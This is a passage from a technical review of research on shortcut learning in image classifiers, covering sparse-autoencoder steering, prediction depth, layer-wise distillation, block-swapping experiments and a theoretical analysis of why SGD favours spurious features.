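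Most of the features selected on balanced data came from late layers. When Hameed and colleagues selected features on unbalanced data, more of them came from early layers, which they attribute to strong spurious features in those layers. Adding early layers therefore brings in more spurious features as well as core ones, and the method needs balanced data to tell them apart.

Uselis and Oh's results suggest a different benefit of using an earlier layer. With balanced images, their probes did equally well on the last two layers before the readout, but with correlated images, they did seven points better on the earlier of the two. An earlier layer may therefore be most useful when balanced images aren't available. Hameed and colleagues designed their method for a different setting.

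### Which layers can be steered?

One can also turn a feature up, rather than remove it, and see how the output changes. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) set one sparse-autoencoder feature at a time to a high value at every token, and measured how the model's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. They did this for every layer of CLIP's ViT-B/32. Their *steerability* score is close to 1 if all the probability moves to a single word, and about 1/n if it spreads evenly over n words. They count a feature as steerable if it scores above 0.10.

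In the deeper layers, typically 10 to 15% of features were steerable. In a sample of 12,000 features from layer 11, the last layer, 1,322 passed the threshold, and about 100 moved nearly all the probability to one word. Steering features from this layer gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words, compared with 50 for ordinary neurons. This comparison favors the autoencoder, because it has 64 times as many features as the layer has neurons, and Joseph and colleagues sampled a quarter of the features and a quarter of the neurons.

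Steerability shows that a feature can change the output, but not that it does so at its normal strength. Joseph and colleagues raised activations to 150, beyond which increases had no further effect. They acknowledge that this may push the model into states it would never reach on its own, particularly for features that normally act with others.

Their suppression experiments are better evidence that the classifier uses the feature. For each layer, they found the features that were more active when a spurious feature was present, and set them to zero. The tasks were classifying birds in Waterbirds and gender in CelebA, where blond hair was the spurious feature. Under the strict condition, they chose the set of features that gave the best overall and worst-group accuracy on validation images. Under the relaxed condition, they accepted losses of up to 4% in the other groups. The table shows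 worst-group accuracy on the test images.

| | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.8% | 22.4% |
| Best layer, strict | 81.1% (layers 7 and 8) | 24.6% (layer 2) |
| Best layer, relaxed | 86.7% (layer 9) | 36.6% (layer 5) |

Suppressing random features changed these figures by at most about one point, so the effect depended on which features were suppressed. Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse features such as backgrounds are best removed early, before the model mixes them with other features, while local ones such as hair are easier to separate later.

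The two rank in the same order under both conditions, which supports this idea, but the evidence is thin. The percentages are consistent with groups of 180 images for CelebA and 642 for Waterbirds, so the gains under the strict condition amount to 6 and 14 images. The best layer was also chosen by its result on the test images, from twelve layers and several types of autoencoder, and in both datasets the best layer changed when the condition was relaxed. With only one diffuse and one local feature, the difference could also be due to something else, such as how well the autoencoders captured each.

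The results show that the most steerable layer is not necessarily the best place to remove a feature. Steering gave access to the most words at layer 11, next to the output, but suppressing features there did little for Waterbirds, where the best result was 23.8% even under the relaxed condition. By that layer, the background may already have influenced many other features, so setting a few to zero would leave the rest in place.

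## At what depth does a shortcut settle the prediction?

For some images, the activations in an early layer already indicate the network's final answer, while for others this happens only near the output. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) introduced *prediction depth* to measure this.

They store the activations of the training images at the input, after a series of layers, and at the output. At each of these points, a *nearest-neighbour classifier* finds the k training images whose activations are closest to those of a given image, and returns their most common label. Baldock and colleagues use k = 30. The prediction depth of an image x is the earliest point from which this classifier and every later one agree with the network:

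PD(x) = min { l : f<sub>j</sub>(x) = f(x) for every j ≥ l }

Here f<sub>j</sub>(x) is the label from the nearest-neighbour classifier at point j, and f(x) is the network's own answer.

The next table gives an invented example for a lesion photograph with and without the coloured square. B stands for "benign" and M for "malignant".

| Photograph | Input | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Network's answer | Prediction depth |
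|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the square | M | B | B | B | B | B | B | 1 |
| Without the square | B | B | M | B | M | M | M | 4 |

Without the square, the classifier after block 2 gives the network's final answer but the one after block 3 does not, so the prediction depth is 4. This depth does not depend on whether the network's answer is correct.

Baldock and colleagues trained ResNet-18, VGG16 and a fully connected network on four datasets of small images. ResNet-18's mean depth was lowest for Fashion-MNIST, which shows items of clothing, followed by photographed digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is roughly how a person would rank their difficulty. Depths were similar across random seeds, and VGG16's depths agreed better with ResNet-18's than with the fully connected network's. The networks also tended to learn low-depth images earlier in training, and to classify such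 images correctly more often when they hadn't been trained on them.

### Are shortcuts the features that settle early?

Murali and colleagues use prediction depth to measure how easy a feature is for a network, which lets them test their hypothesis that shortcuts are easier than core features. Early layers tend to learn easy features, and networks learn these first, so a shortcut should appear as a peak at low prediction depths soon after training begins. Murali and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful for a model if breaking its correlation with the label makes the label harder to predict.

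In the stacked pictures described at the start, the digits that the network relied on had a mean depth of 2.2, the clothes below them 3.9, and the airplanes and cars that it ignored 6.8. The pattern was the same when Japanese characters (mean depth 5) replaced the clothes as the core feature. With the upper picture blanked out, accuracy was 98.3% after training with airplanes and cars in that position, and 50.5% after training with digits there.

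The white patch, which gave variable results, had a mean depth of 1.1, close to the 2.2 of the digits below it. Murali and colleagues suggest that when two features are almost equally easy, the random starting weights determine which one the network learns. However, the same mean depths appear in their VGG16 experiments, so these values may not apply to the ResNet-18 that classified the stacks.

In another experiment, VGG16 was trained on ten classes of Japanese characters, with and without a white patch whose location indicated the class. The patch lowered the mean depth at which the prediction settled from 5.25 to 1.06. The network trained with patches classified only about 8% of the original images correctly, compared with about 98% for the network trained without them.

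As a check, Murali and colleagues replaced prediction depth with the uncertainty of a group of linear models, which have no hidden layers. Average uncertainty was 0.107 with the patch and 1.04 without it, and the datasets kept the same order of difficulty. In this case, one could see that the patch was an easy feature without examining the network's layers.

Murali and colleagues also tested a natural background by training ResNet-18 to distinguish cows from birds. In one training set, 90% of the images showed cows on grass or birds on water. The depth distribution had a peak at layer 1, and accuracy fell from 97.2% in training to 59.9% on test images that reversed the pairing. When they balanced the backgrounds in training, the distribution shifted towards later layers and test accuracy rose to 80.2%. This comparison is better evidence than an early peak alone, because the task stays the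 same and only the correlation changes.

### Early answers in chest X-rays

Murali and colleagues looked for the same pattern in medical images, using DenseNet-121, a 121-layer convolutional network. In one dataset, X-rays of patients with COVID-19 came from public GitHub collections and the negative X-rays came from a hospital archive. In the other, 90% of the pneumonia images came from one archive and 90% of the healthy images from another. In both datasets, the distribution of depths at which predictions settled had a very high peak between layers 1 and 4. Such early predictions are suspicious because these diseases are hard to diagnose even for people. Heatmaps for layer 4 also highlighted areas outside the lungs.

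The third test used a spurious feature within a single archive. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, a collection of air around the lung, by inserting a tube called a chest drain, so many X-rays labelled with the disease show a drain. The network's AUC was 0.94 when the diseased patients had drains and 0.74 when they did not, with the same healthy patients in both comparisons. The mean prediction depth was 53.4 for the dataset in which every diseased patient had a drain and 75.3 for the one in which none did. Both differences suggest that the network relied on the drain, although patients with and without one may also differ in how visible their disease is.

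After one pass through the training data, the depth distribution had peaks at layers 4, 40 and 88. The peaks at layers 4 and 40 stayed nearly constant as training continued, while the one at layer 88 grew. Murali and colleagues treat the two stable peaks as signs of spurious features, and note that accuracy and AUC curves do not reveal them. But Baldock and colleagues found that easy images generally settle in early layers and early in training, so a stable peak in an early layer could also come from images in which the disease is obvious.

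Measuring depth this early in training requires an extra rule, because an untrained network's predictions have not settled. Murali and colleagues use 29 neighbours and ignore any vote within 0.1 of an even split (12 to 17 votes for the disease). If the vote is that close at any of the last three layers, the depth is undefined. The share of images with undefined depth fell during training as the peak at layer 88 grew.

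Their heatmaps come from applying Grad-CAM to a smooth version of the nearest-neighbour classifier at the chosen layer. A heatmap that highlights the drain therefore explains that classifier's answer, but the network's later layers may use other evidence. The difference in AUC is more informative about the network itself.

### Comparing depth distributions

An average can hide a change that affects only some images. Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024), in *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, combine prediction depth with *KL divergence*, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, to identify the layers where a shortcut's features appear. For depth distributions P and Q, it is

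D<sub>KL</sub>(P ‖ Q) = Σ<sub>l</sub> P(l) log [P(l) / Q(l)]

Let P(l) be the share of images whose prediction settles at layer l when the shortcut is present, and Q(l) the share when it is absent. The shares below are invented.

| Layers | With the shortcut | Without it | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60% | 10% | +1.08 |
| Middle | 20% | 40% | −0.14 |
| Late | 20% | 50% | −0.18 |

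The KL divergence is about 0.75, and the positive contribution comes from the early layers, where the shortcut increased the share of images that settle. KL divergence ignores the order of the layers, so an equally large shift towards late layers could give the same value. It also becomes infinite if some images settle at a layer with the shortcut and none do without it, so small samples need smoothing.

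The 2024 study reports that this approach isolated the relevant layers for several shortcuts, architectures and datasets. It also reports that a shortcut's visual complexity, the depth at which its features appear, and how much the model relies on it are correlated. This fits Murali and colleagues' hypothesis if simpler shortcuts appear in earlier layers and the model relies on them more. But simple and complex shortcuts can also differ in size and contrast, so the correlation cannot isolate the effect of complexity.

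A follow-up by Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, allows a rough check of this relation. They added one of three artificial features to chest X-rays and ISIC images: faint noise over the whole image, a small square in a fixed place, or a small square in a random place. They measured reliance on the feature as the disparity between the share of diseased images the model recognised when the feature agreed with the training correlation and the share it recognised when the feature did not. A disparity of 1 means the model recognised all of the first group and none of the second.

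When the feature matched the label in 95% of training images, the disparities for noise, fixed squares and randomly placed squares were 0.94, 0.91 and 0.79 on the X-rays, and 0.96, 0.86 and 0.70 on the lesions. This is the expected order if noise is the simplest feature and a randomly placed square the most complex. But at a 75% match, fixed squares had the largest disparity on the lesions (0.25, 0.27 and 0.19). A network trained without these features also had a disparity of 0.41 when tested on lesion images with noise. Noise can therefore change predictions without being a shortcut, probably because it damages useful texture, so the disparity is an imperfect measure of how much a network relies on a feature.

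The follow-up compares layers using linear probes instead of prediction depth. Boland and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on X-rays with or without a perfectly predictive feature, either noise or squares, and then trained a probe for the disease at each layer. They measured each probe's confidence by how far its estimated probabilities lay from 0.5. With noise, the probes were far more confident than those of the clean network in the earliest layers, while with squares this happened mainly in later layers. Boland and colleagues attribute the difference to noise being a low-level feature that needs little processing.

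Some of the difference may come from the probes. Each one averages a layer's feature map over all positions, which dilutes a small square but not noise that covers the whole image. The noise values also ranged from 0 to 0.15, so adding them would raise the average brightness by about 0.075, which a pooled probe could easily detect. Probes at the square's position might detect it in much earlier layers.

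### Training the intermediate layers

If a shortcut makes the intermediate layers too confident, correcting those layers should reduce reliance on it. Boland and colleagues tested this by training a *specialist teacher*, a network that learns the task from a small, balanced set of images without the shortcut. The teacher used 20% of the training data. A second network, the student, learned from the rest, which contained the shortcut, and also had to match the teacher's predictions at several depths:

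L = L<sub>CE</sub> + Σ<sub>i</sub> α<sub>i</sub> D<sub>KL</sub>(p<sub>i</sub> ‖ q<sub>i</sub>)

L<sub>CE</sub> is the usual classification loss, p<sub>i</sub> and q<sub>i</sub> are the class probabilities from the student's and teacher's probes at layer i, and α<sub>i</sub> is a weight. The KL divergence compares these class probabilities at one layer, not distributions of prediction depth. The student also matched the teacher's final output.

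The table shows the disparity for ResNet-18 when the feature predicted the label perfectly in training. In the last row, training used no teacher and instead penalised confident predictions at the intermediate layers.

| Training | X-rays, noise | X-rays, fixed square | Lesions, noise | Lesions, fixed square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Final output matched | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
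| Final output and 5 layers matched | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Final output and 17 layers matched | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Confidence penalty, no teacher | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

(For randomly placed squares, the paper gives identical disparities for X-rays and lesions at every number of layers, so one set is probably a copying error.)

Matching intermediate layers helped much more than matching the final output alone. Part of the gain may come from giving more total weight to imitating the teacher, since each additional layer adds a term to the loss. A fairer comparison would give the same total weight to matching the final output alone.

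The last row suggests that limiting confidence is enough to remove most of the disparity. The teacher's main advantage was accuracy. Matching five layers to the teacher gave an AUC 0.02 to 0.07 higher than the confidence penalty did. These results support the view that overconfident intermediate layers contribute to the problem, but not the claim that the probes found the right layers for each shortcut. When Boland and colleagues matched five layers, they chose a new random set every epoch, so training eventually covered the whole network. A direct test would match only early layers in one student and only late layers in another. If the probes found the right layers, the early layers should matter more for noise and the late ones for squares.

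### Where the inference can fail

A prediction can settle early because of a legitimate feature. Baldock and colleagues found that small garden birds were among the easiest birds in CIFAR-10 for their networks to classify. A peak at layer 1 is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut unless it is compared with results on the same task with the correlation removed, as in the experiment with cows and birds.

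A shortcut can also settle the prediction in a late layer. Murali and colleagues' hypothesis is about which of two features the network recognises in fewer layers, and it sets no fixed depth. If a network needs 80 layers to recognise a disease and 50 to recognise a chest drain, the drain is the easier feature, but it produces no peak near the input, so a search of only the first few layers would miss it.

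The two labels should be balanced among the stored images. In the ISIC split described earlier, 88% of the training images are benign, so 30 neighbours chosen at random would include about 26 benign ones. Even if a layer carried no information about the lesion, its nearest-neighbour classifier would almost always return "benign". Nearly every image that the network classifies as benign could then get a depth of 0, with or without a patch.

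Depths are also best computed on new images, separately for each combination of label and spurious feature. Baldock and colleagues found that birds flying against a blue background resembled airplanes to the network. The network tended to settle early on the wrong class when such a bird was new, but settled late when the bird was in the training set, because it had to connect that bird with other birds. A malignant lesion with a colour patch might behave the same way, so pooling it with benign lesions would blur the effect of the patch.

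The choice of distance can affect the layer at which a small feature appears to settle the prediction. Suppose the distance between two photographs is the sum of the differences at 49 cells, with an average of 10 per cell. A square that appears in only one of them might add 10 to a total of 490, far too little to determine which photographs are neighbours. A linear probe can give more weight to the channels that respond to the square, but a nearest-neighbour classifier can't, so the square may seem to settle the prediction at a later layer than the one where a probe first detects it.

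Murali and colleagues add up absolute differences and reduce large feature maps to 8 by 8 positions. They found that varying the number of neighbours between 5 and 30 made little difference. For speed, the tool in *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses approximate neighbours and keeps only the main directions in which the activations vary. Keeping only the main directions carries the same risk for a small square here as it does with probes.

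Training choices also affect depth. Baldock and colleagues trained one network on part of CIFAR-10 with a very small learning rate and a loss that did not reward confidence. Its training images separated into classes only in the last layers, unlike those of a network trained in the usual way. Depths are therefore comparable only between networks trained the same way.

Finally, prediction depth shows where an answer becomes available to a nearest-neighbour classifier, not which layer produced it. An image can have a depth of 0 because its raw pixels already resemble those of its class. The network may also reach the same answer later from different evidence. For example, a colour patch could make a photograph's nearest neighbours in the early layers benign, while the final layers rely on the lesion's smooth outline. The depth would be low, but removing the patch would not change the prediction.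 Finding the layers that learned a shortcut requires changing how they train, and such experiments suggest the learning is spread over much of the network.

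## Which layers learn the shortcut during training?

In their 2025 study of localisation, Tsoy and Konstantinov looked for the layers that learn a shortcut. They trained some of a network's layers on data with the spurious correlation (*skewed* data) and the others on data without it (*clean* data), then counted the errors. They did this with three datasets and four architectures. The errors below are on clean test images unless stated otherwise.

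Tsoy and Konstantinov tested rare and common versions of a skew in each of three datasets. In CIFAR-10, a handwritten digit in the corner of each picture serves as a watermark. The digit is random in the clean data but often indicates the class in the skewed data. In Waterbirds, the skew is the usual link between bird and background. In CelebA, it is a link between hair colour and gender, created by choosing which photographs to include. The next table covers the common versions, with the stronger of two watermarks, in pretrained networks fine-tuned with the AdamW optimiser. DeiT-Ti is a small vision transformer, and the other three are convolutional networks.

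| Error after clean → skewed training | CIFAR-10 | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 3.4% → 17.5% | 2.0% → 19.9% | 5.8% → 20.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 4.3% → 25.3% | 2.1% → 18.2% | 5.9% → 19.4% |
| VGG-11 | 7.2% → 52.4% | 2.5% → 25.3% | 6.0% → 21.3% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 1.9% → 11.6% | 0.8% → 10.9% | 5.8% → 20.8% |

Since the clean CIFAR-10 pictures contain digits too, the extra errors come from the correlation and not from an unfamiliar object in the corner.

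### Encoding and forgetting

Tsoy and Konstantinov divide each network into six blocks. Block 0 is the first layer, blocks 1 to 4 are the layers in between, and block 5 is the final linear layer (the readout). They then train two networks in parallel. The first, which we call the *donor*, trains on one kind of data. The second, the *hybrid*, shares a chosen set of blocks B with the donor and trains its remaining blocks on the other kind of data.

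Let E<sub>clean</sub> and E<sub>skewed</sub> be the errors of networks trained entirely on one kind of data. The error that the skew adds splits into two parts:

E<sub>skewed</sub> − E<sub>clean</sub> = (E<sub>skewed</sub> − E<sub>hybrid</sub>) + (E<sub>hybrid</sub> − E<sub>clean</sub>)

*Spurious feature encoding* uses a clean donor. The shared blocks B have had no reason to make the digit useful for classification, while the rest of the hybrid learns from skewed data and would rely on the digit if it could. The share of the added error that disappears measures how much the shortcut needs B to learn from the correlation:

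Encoding(B) = (E<sub>skewed</sub> − E<sub>hybrid</sub>) / (E<sub>skewed</sub> − E<sub>clean</sub>)

*Core feature forgetting* uses a skewed donor. The rest of the hybrid now learns from clean data, so it should use the core features if B still supplies them. The share of the added error that remains measures how far B has lost them:

Forgetting(B) = (E<sub>hybrid</sub> − E<sub>clean</sub>) / (E<sub>skewed</sub> − E<sub>clean</sub>)

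For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the added error is 25.3 − 4.3 = 21 percentage points. The table shows how the hybrids' errors change as B grows from the first block to the whole network. These errors are approximate because they are calculated from the average shares.

| Shared blocks B | Encoding | Error if B is clean and the rest skewed | Forgetting | Error if B is skewed and the rest clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
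| 0 | 2% | 24.8% | 0% | 4.3% |
| 0–1 | 13% | 22.6% | 1% | 4.5% |
| 0–2 | 39% | 17.1% | 3% | 4.9% |
| 0–3 | 85% | 7.5% | 5% | 5.3% |
| 0–4 | 100% | 4.2% | 24% | 9.4% |
| 0–5 | 100% | 4.3% | 100% | 25.3% |

Training blocks 0 to 3 on clean data removes 85% of the added error, even when block 4 and the readout still learn from skewed data. If blocks 0 to 3 instead learn from skewed data and block 4 and the readout learn from clean data, the error is just 5.3%. The early and middle blocks therefore encode the digit without losing much of what the network needs to recognise the objects. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that a network first encodes the spurious feature and then progressively loses the core features in its deeper blocks.

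A block's encoding score measures how much further training of that block on the skewed data contributed to the errors, not whether the feature is present there. The first layer scores only 2%, but a probe might still detect the digit there easily, because both networks start from the same pretrained weights, whose first layer already responds to edges and strokes.

### Where encoding happens

The depth at which a network encodes a feature varies with both the feature and the architecture. The next table shows how many percentage points each block adds to the encoding score when blocks are added to B in order, starting with the first.

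| Dataset and model | Block 0 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DeiT-Ti | 1 | 40 | 40 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 2 | 11 | 26 | 46 | 16 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | −1 | 2 | 18 | 72 | 9 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt-T | −2 | 7 | 25 | 68 | 3 | 0 |
| Waterbirds, DeiT-Ti | 1 | 19 | 30 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-18 | 7 | 12 | 19 | 27 | 35 | 0 |
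| Waterbirds, VGG-11 | 5 | 10 | 19 | 52 | 15 | 1 |
| Waterbirds, ConvNeXt-T | 7 | 3 | 15 | 62 | 13 | 0 |
| CelebA, DeiT-Ti | 2 | 5 | 9 | 19 | 59 | 7 |
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 1 | −3 | 9 | 23 | 65 | 6 |
| CelebA, VGG-11 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 28 | 60 | 0 |
| CelebA, ConvNeXt-T | −1 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 59 | 18 |

DeiT-Ti does about 80% of its encoding of the watermark in blocks 1 and 2. The convolutional networks do most of theirs in later blocks, possibly because their receptive fields need several layers to cover the whole digit. On CelebA, the four architectures are much more alike, with about 60% of the encoding in block 4. Hair colour and gender probably require features that exist only near the end of these networks.

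Tsoy and Konstantinov also calculated how much of the variation in these scores each choice explains. For encoding, the dataset explains 45.7% and the architecture 26.3%. Together they explain 83.8%, which is more than the sum, so the effect of the dataset depends on the architecture. Forgetting depends more on the optimiser (33.5%) and on whether the skew is rare or common (21.0%), which together explain 57.0%. For example, in DeiT-Ti trained on CIFAR-10 with AdamW, the readout's share of forgetting was 64% with a rare skew and 81% with a common one. With SGD, a simpler optimiser, the shares were 72% and 85%.

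Networks trained from scratch encoded the shortcut in earlier layers than pretrained ones. The first layer of a pretrained DeiT-Ti accounted for 1% of the encoding on CIFAR-10, compared with 24% when the network started from random weights, or 75% with the weaker watermark. A pretrained first layer already has useful filters, so fine-tuning probably changes it little. In ResNet-18, block 0 accounted for 7% of the encoding of the Waterbirds background after pretraining and 17% when the network was trained from scratch. The optimiser explained only 2.1% of the variation in forgetting among networks trained from scratch, so its importance after pretraining may not carry over to other ways of training.

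### Why the readout can explain most of the errors or almost none

In all twelve combinations of dataset and fine-tuned architecture, the readout accounts for between 67% and 88% of the forgetting. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it accounts for 76%. Training blocks 0 to 4 on skewed data and only the readout on clean data removes about 16 of the 21 added percentage points.

"Forgetting" is a slightly misleading word for this part of the effect, because the readout comes after the embedding and can't destroy anything in it. The result means that most of the information needed to classify the objects is still in the embedding, but a readout trained on skewed data gives it too little weight. Deep feature reweighting relies on the same fact, although Tsoy and Konstantinov's readout learns from a full clean training set rather than a small balanced one. The clean readout couldn't correct the remaining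 5 points of error, most of which come from block 4.

Pretraining can't be the whole reason the core features survive. ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 had an error of 7.0% after clean training and 48.4% after skewed training. Training only the readout on clean data removed 74% of the added error, nearly the same share as with pretraining. But the added error was twice as large, so about 11 points remained instead of 5.

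When Tsoy and Konstantinov tested the readout alone, it had almost no effect. Three hybrids of the fine-tuned ResNet-18 show the difference.

| Source of the readout | Source of blocks 0 to 4 | Effect on the 21 added points |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean data to fit the donor's blocks | Skewed donor | 16 disappear |
| Clean donor | Trained on skewed data to fit the donor's readout | 0.6 disappear |
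| Skewed donor | Trained on clean data to fit the donor's readout | 0.1 remain |

The first two hybrids both combine a clean readout with skewed earlier blocks, but their errors are about 9% and 25%, respectively. They differ in which part adapts to the other. In the first hybrid, the readout adapts to an embedding that contains both the digit and the object, and learns to rely on the object. In the second, the earlier blocks adapt to the readout. The readout responds to a certain direction in the embedding for each class, and the earlier blocks can learn to move the embedding in that direction whenever they detect the matching digit. The digit can then change the prediction even though the readout never learned to use digits.

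In the reverse case, where the readout comes from the skewed donor and blocks 0 to 4 learn from clean data, these blocks can likewise move the embedding in whatever direction the readout requires for each object. The readout is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for learning the shortcut, although retraining it afterwards corrects most of the errors. This is why blocks throughout a network can learn a shortcut even when correcting the last layer would have the greatest effect.

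Scores for other single blocks don't sum to 100% either. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the encoding scores of the six blocks tested one at a time add up to 144%, and the forgetting scores to 11%. A sum above 100% is possible if the shortcut needs several blocks in a row. Suppose a network can use the digit only if blocks 3 and 4 both learn from the correlation. Clean training of either block would then prevent the shortcut, so each would score 100%. If learning in either block were enough, both would score zero. The scores for ResNet-18 on CelebA add up to almost exactly zero, which suggests that when any single block is trained clean, the others can still produce the shortcut.

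Replacing one block can also increase the error. In VGG-11 on CelebA, sharing block 4 with a clean donor raised the error from 21.3% to 32.5%, giving this block an encoding score of −73%. The hybrid had learned the shortcut, since its error was only 0.5% on test images where the correlation always holds. Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest that the clean block was poorly suited to the spurious feature, and that the other blocks compensated by mixing spurious and core features, which damaged the core ones.

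### Training single blocks differently

If these scores identify the blocks responsible, they should predict the effect of changing how a block learns. Tsoy and Konstantinov tested this by retraining DeiT-Ti, ResNet-18 and VGG-11 on the skewed versions of all three datasets. They raised or lowered the learning rate by a factor of 3, or the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) by a factor of 10, in one block or two neighbouring ones. In a separate experiment, they trained the readout first, then the whole network briefly, and then froze every block except one.

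For each run, they calculated the share of the lost clean accuracy that the change recovered. They then fitted a regression to predict this share from the encoding and forgetting scores.

| Change | Runs | Variation explained by the regression | Do the scores help to predict the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate | 99 | 36% | Yes |
| Lower learning rate | 99 | 54% | Yes |
| Higher weight decay | 99 | 7% | No |
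| Lower weight decay | 99 | 5% | No |
| Freezing all but one block | 54 | 32% | Yes |

The regression also includes indicators for the first and last layers, so the encoding and forgetting scores don't account for all the variation in the third column. The "yes" entries refer to tests at the 5% significance level. The runs come from only nine combinations of model and dataset, so they aren't fully independent and the tests may overstate certainty.

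The estimated effects of the learning rate are in the expected direction but small. For a middle block that accounts for half of the encoding and none of the forgetting, the regression predicts that cutting the block's learning rate to a third recovers about 5% of the lost accuracy, while tripling it increases the accuracy loss by 13%. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this is a gain of about 1 percentage point or a loss of about 3, whereas training the readout on clean data gains 16 points.

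A slower learning rate also has the opposite effect in blocks with high forgetting scores, perhaps because these blocks need to keep learning to use the core features. A setting that helps in one network may therefore do harm in another, so Tsoy and Konstantinov recommend choosing layer-wise treatments separately for each dataset and architecture.

Using blocks from a clean network may also increase error if the correlation persists in use. Tsoy and Konstantinov tested hybrids on CIFAR-10 images in which the digit always indicated the class. A fully skewed ResNet-18 had an error of 0.3%. With a clean donor for blocks 0 to 4, the error was 4.2%, the same as for a fully clean network, so training only the readout on skewed data gave no benefit from the digit. When block 4 also learned from skewed data, the error fell to 1.3%, so training just one block before the readout on skewed data recovered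 most of the advantage.

A shortcut's effect on deeper layers also depends on how it is distributed across images and classes. In *Measuring the Layer-Wise Impact of Image Shortcuts on Deep Model Features*, a workshop study that preceded their main one, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) added patch-like features to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and trained convolutional networks on them. The features affected deeper layers more when they appeared in every image of the target class rather than only some, and more when they were limited to one class rather than occurring in several. They identified the loss of core features as a key cause of the drop in accuracy.

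The ISIC colour patch has only one of these two properties, because it appears only in benign images but in just 47% of those in the training split described earlier. It is therefore unclear from the workshop results at which depth the patch would have the most effect.

### Why training favours the spurious feature

These experiments compare networks after training, so they don't explain how the spurious feature gains an advantage during training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves how this happens in a much simpler setting. Each input is a list of d numbers, each either +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, as in the earlier example with the two halves of a patch. No linear rule can compute this label. The third number is the spurious feature, which equals the label in a fraction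 1 − λ of the examples. The remaining d − 3 numbers are noise.

The network has one hidden layer of p neurons:

f(x) = (1/p) Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>j</sub> max(0, w<sub>j</sub> · x)

The sign of f(x) is the prediction. Let w<sub>sp</sub> be a neuron's weight on the spurious number, and w<sub>sig</sub> the size of the part of its weight vector that helps to compute the true label. Early in training, the sizes of these weights change at each step by about

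Δw<sub>sp</sub> ≈ η (w<sub>sp</sub> + θ)

Δw<sub>sig</sub> ≲ η (w<sub>sig</sub> + θ log<sup>C</sup>(d) / √d)

where η is the learning rate, θ is the initial length of the neuron's weight vector and C is a constant. Both weights grow in proportion to their own size, so neither is growing exponentially faster than the other. But w<sub>sp</sub> also gets a constant push of θ at every step, and the corresponding push for w<sub>sig</sub> is smaller by a factor of √d, apart from the logarithm. With 10,000 inputs, √d is 100.

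The core feature's weights get a smaller gradient because neither of its two numbers predicts the label on its own. A neuron can learn about the pair only from examples in which these two numbers determine whether the neuron is active. Such examples are rare early in training because thousands of noise inputs usually determine this instead. The spurious number does predict the label on its own, so most examples move its weight in the same direction.

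Once w<sub>sp</sub> is large, it also starts to suppress the core feature. The network now confidently and correctly classifies the examples in which the spurious feature matches the label, which make up most of the data, so the loss gives them little weight. If γ is the average margin by which the spurious feature determines the prediction, w<sub>sig</sub> grows at a rate roughly proportional to e<sup>−γ</sup>. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if λ shrinks fast enough as d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the spurious feature matches the label and 0% on the others. This happens even when training runs long enough that the network would have learned the core feature if the spurious one were absent.

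The condition on λ is restrictive. It requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, so the share of mismatched examples has to approach zero as the inputs get longer. In Waterbirds, it is fixed at 5%. With a fixed λ, the spurious weight stops growing when the margin reaches

γ* = log[(1 − λ) / λ]

At this margin, the few mismatched examples have such large losses that they balance the many matched ones. They continue to push the network towards the core feature. In a simplified model with a single neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar find that w<sub>sig</sub> then grows exponentially at the rate

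R = 2λ(1 − λ)γ*

and catches up with w<sub>sp</sub> after a training time of about log(√γ* / w<sub>sig</sub>) / R, where w<sub>sig</sub> is its size at the start of this stage. The table applies these formulas with a starting size of 0.01. Training time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

| Examples in which the spurious feature matches the label | γ* | Growth rate R | Time for the core feature to catch up |
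|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.40 | 13 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 0.28 | 18 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.091 | 59 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 0.014 | 404 |

At a learning rate of 0.05, the time of 18 for a 95% match is about 370 steps. Raising the match from 95% to 99.9% makes the delay more than 20 times as long. If training stops early, the network may therefore rely entirely on a spurious feature, even though with more training it would also have used the core one.

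The calculation is idealised, and no one has yet fully proved the result for a network with many neurons and a fixed λ. In simulations with 100 inputs and 10 neurons, the core feature did overtake the spurious one when the correlation was weak enough. The spurious weights shrank but didn't disappear, and the neurons split into those that mainly used the core feature and those that mainly used the spurious one. LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that deep feature reweighting works by giving more weight to the core-feature neurons.

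Image classifiers separate the two features less cleanly, as the mixed neurons in the ISIC study by Le and colleagues showed. The theory also assumes random starting weights, whereas a pretrained network can already recognise many core features. This may partly explain why skewed training added 21 points to the error of the pretrained ResNet-18 but 41 points to the error of the one trained from scratch.

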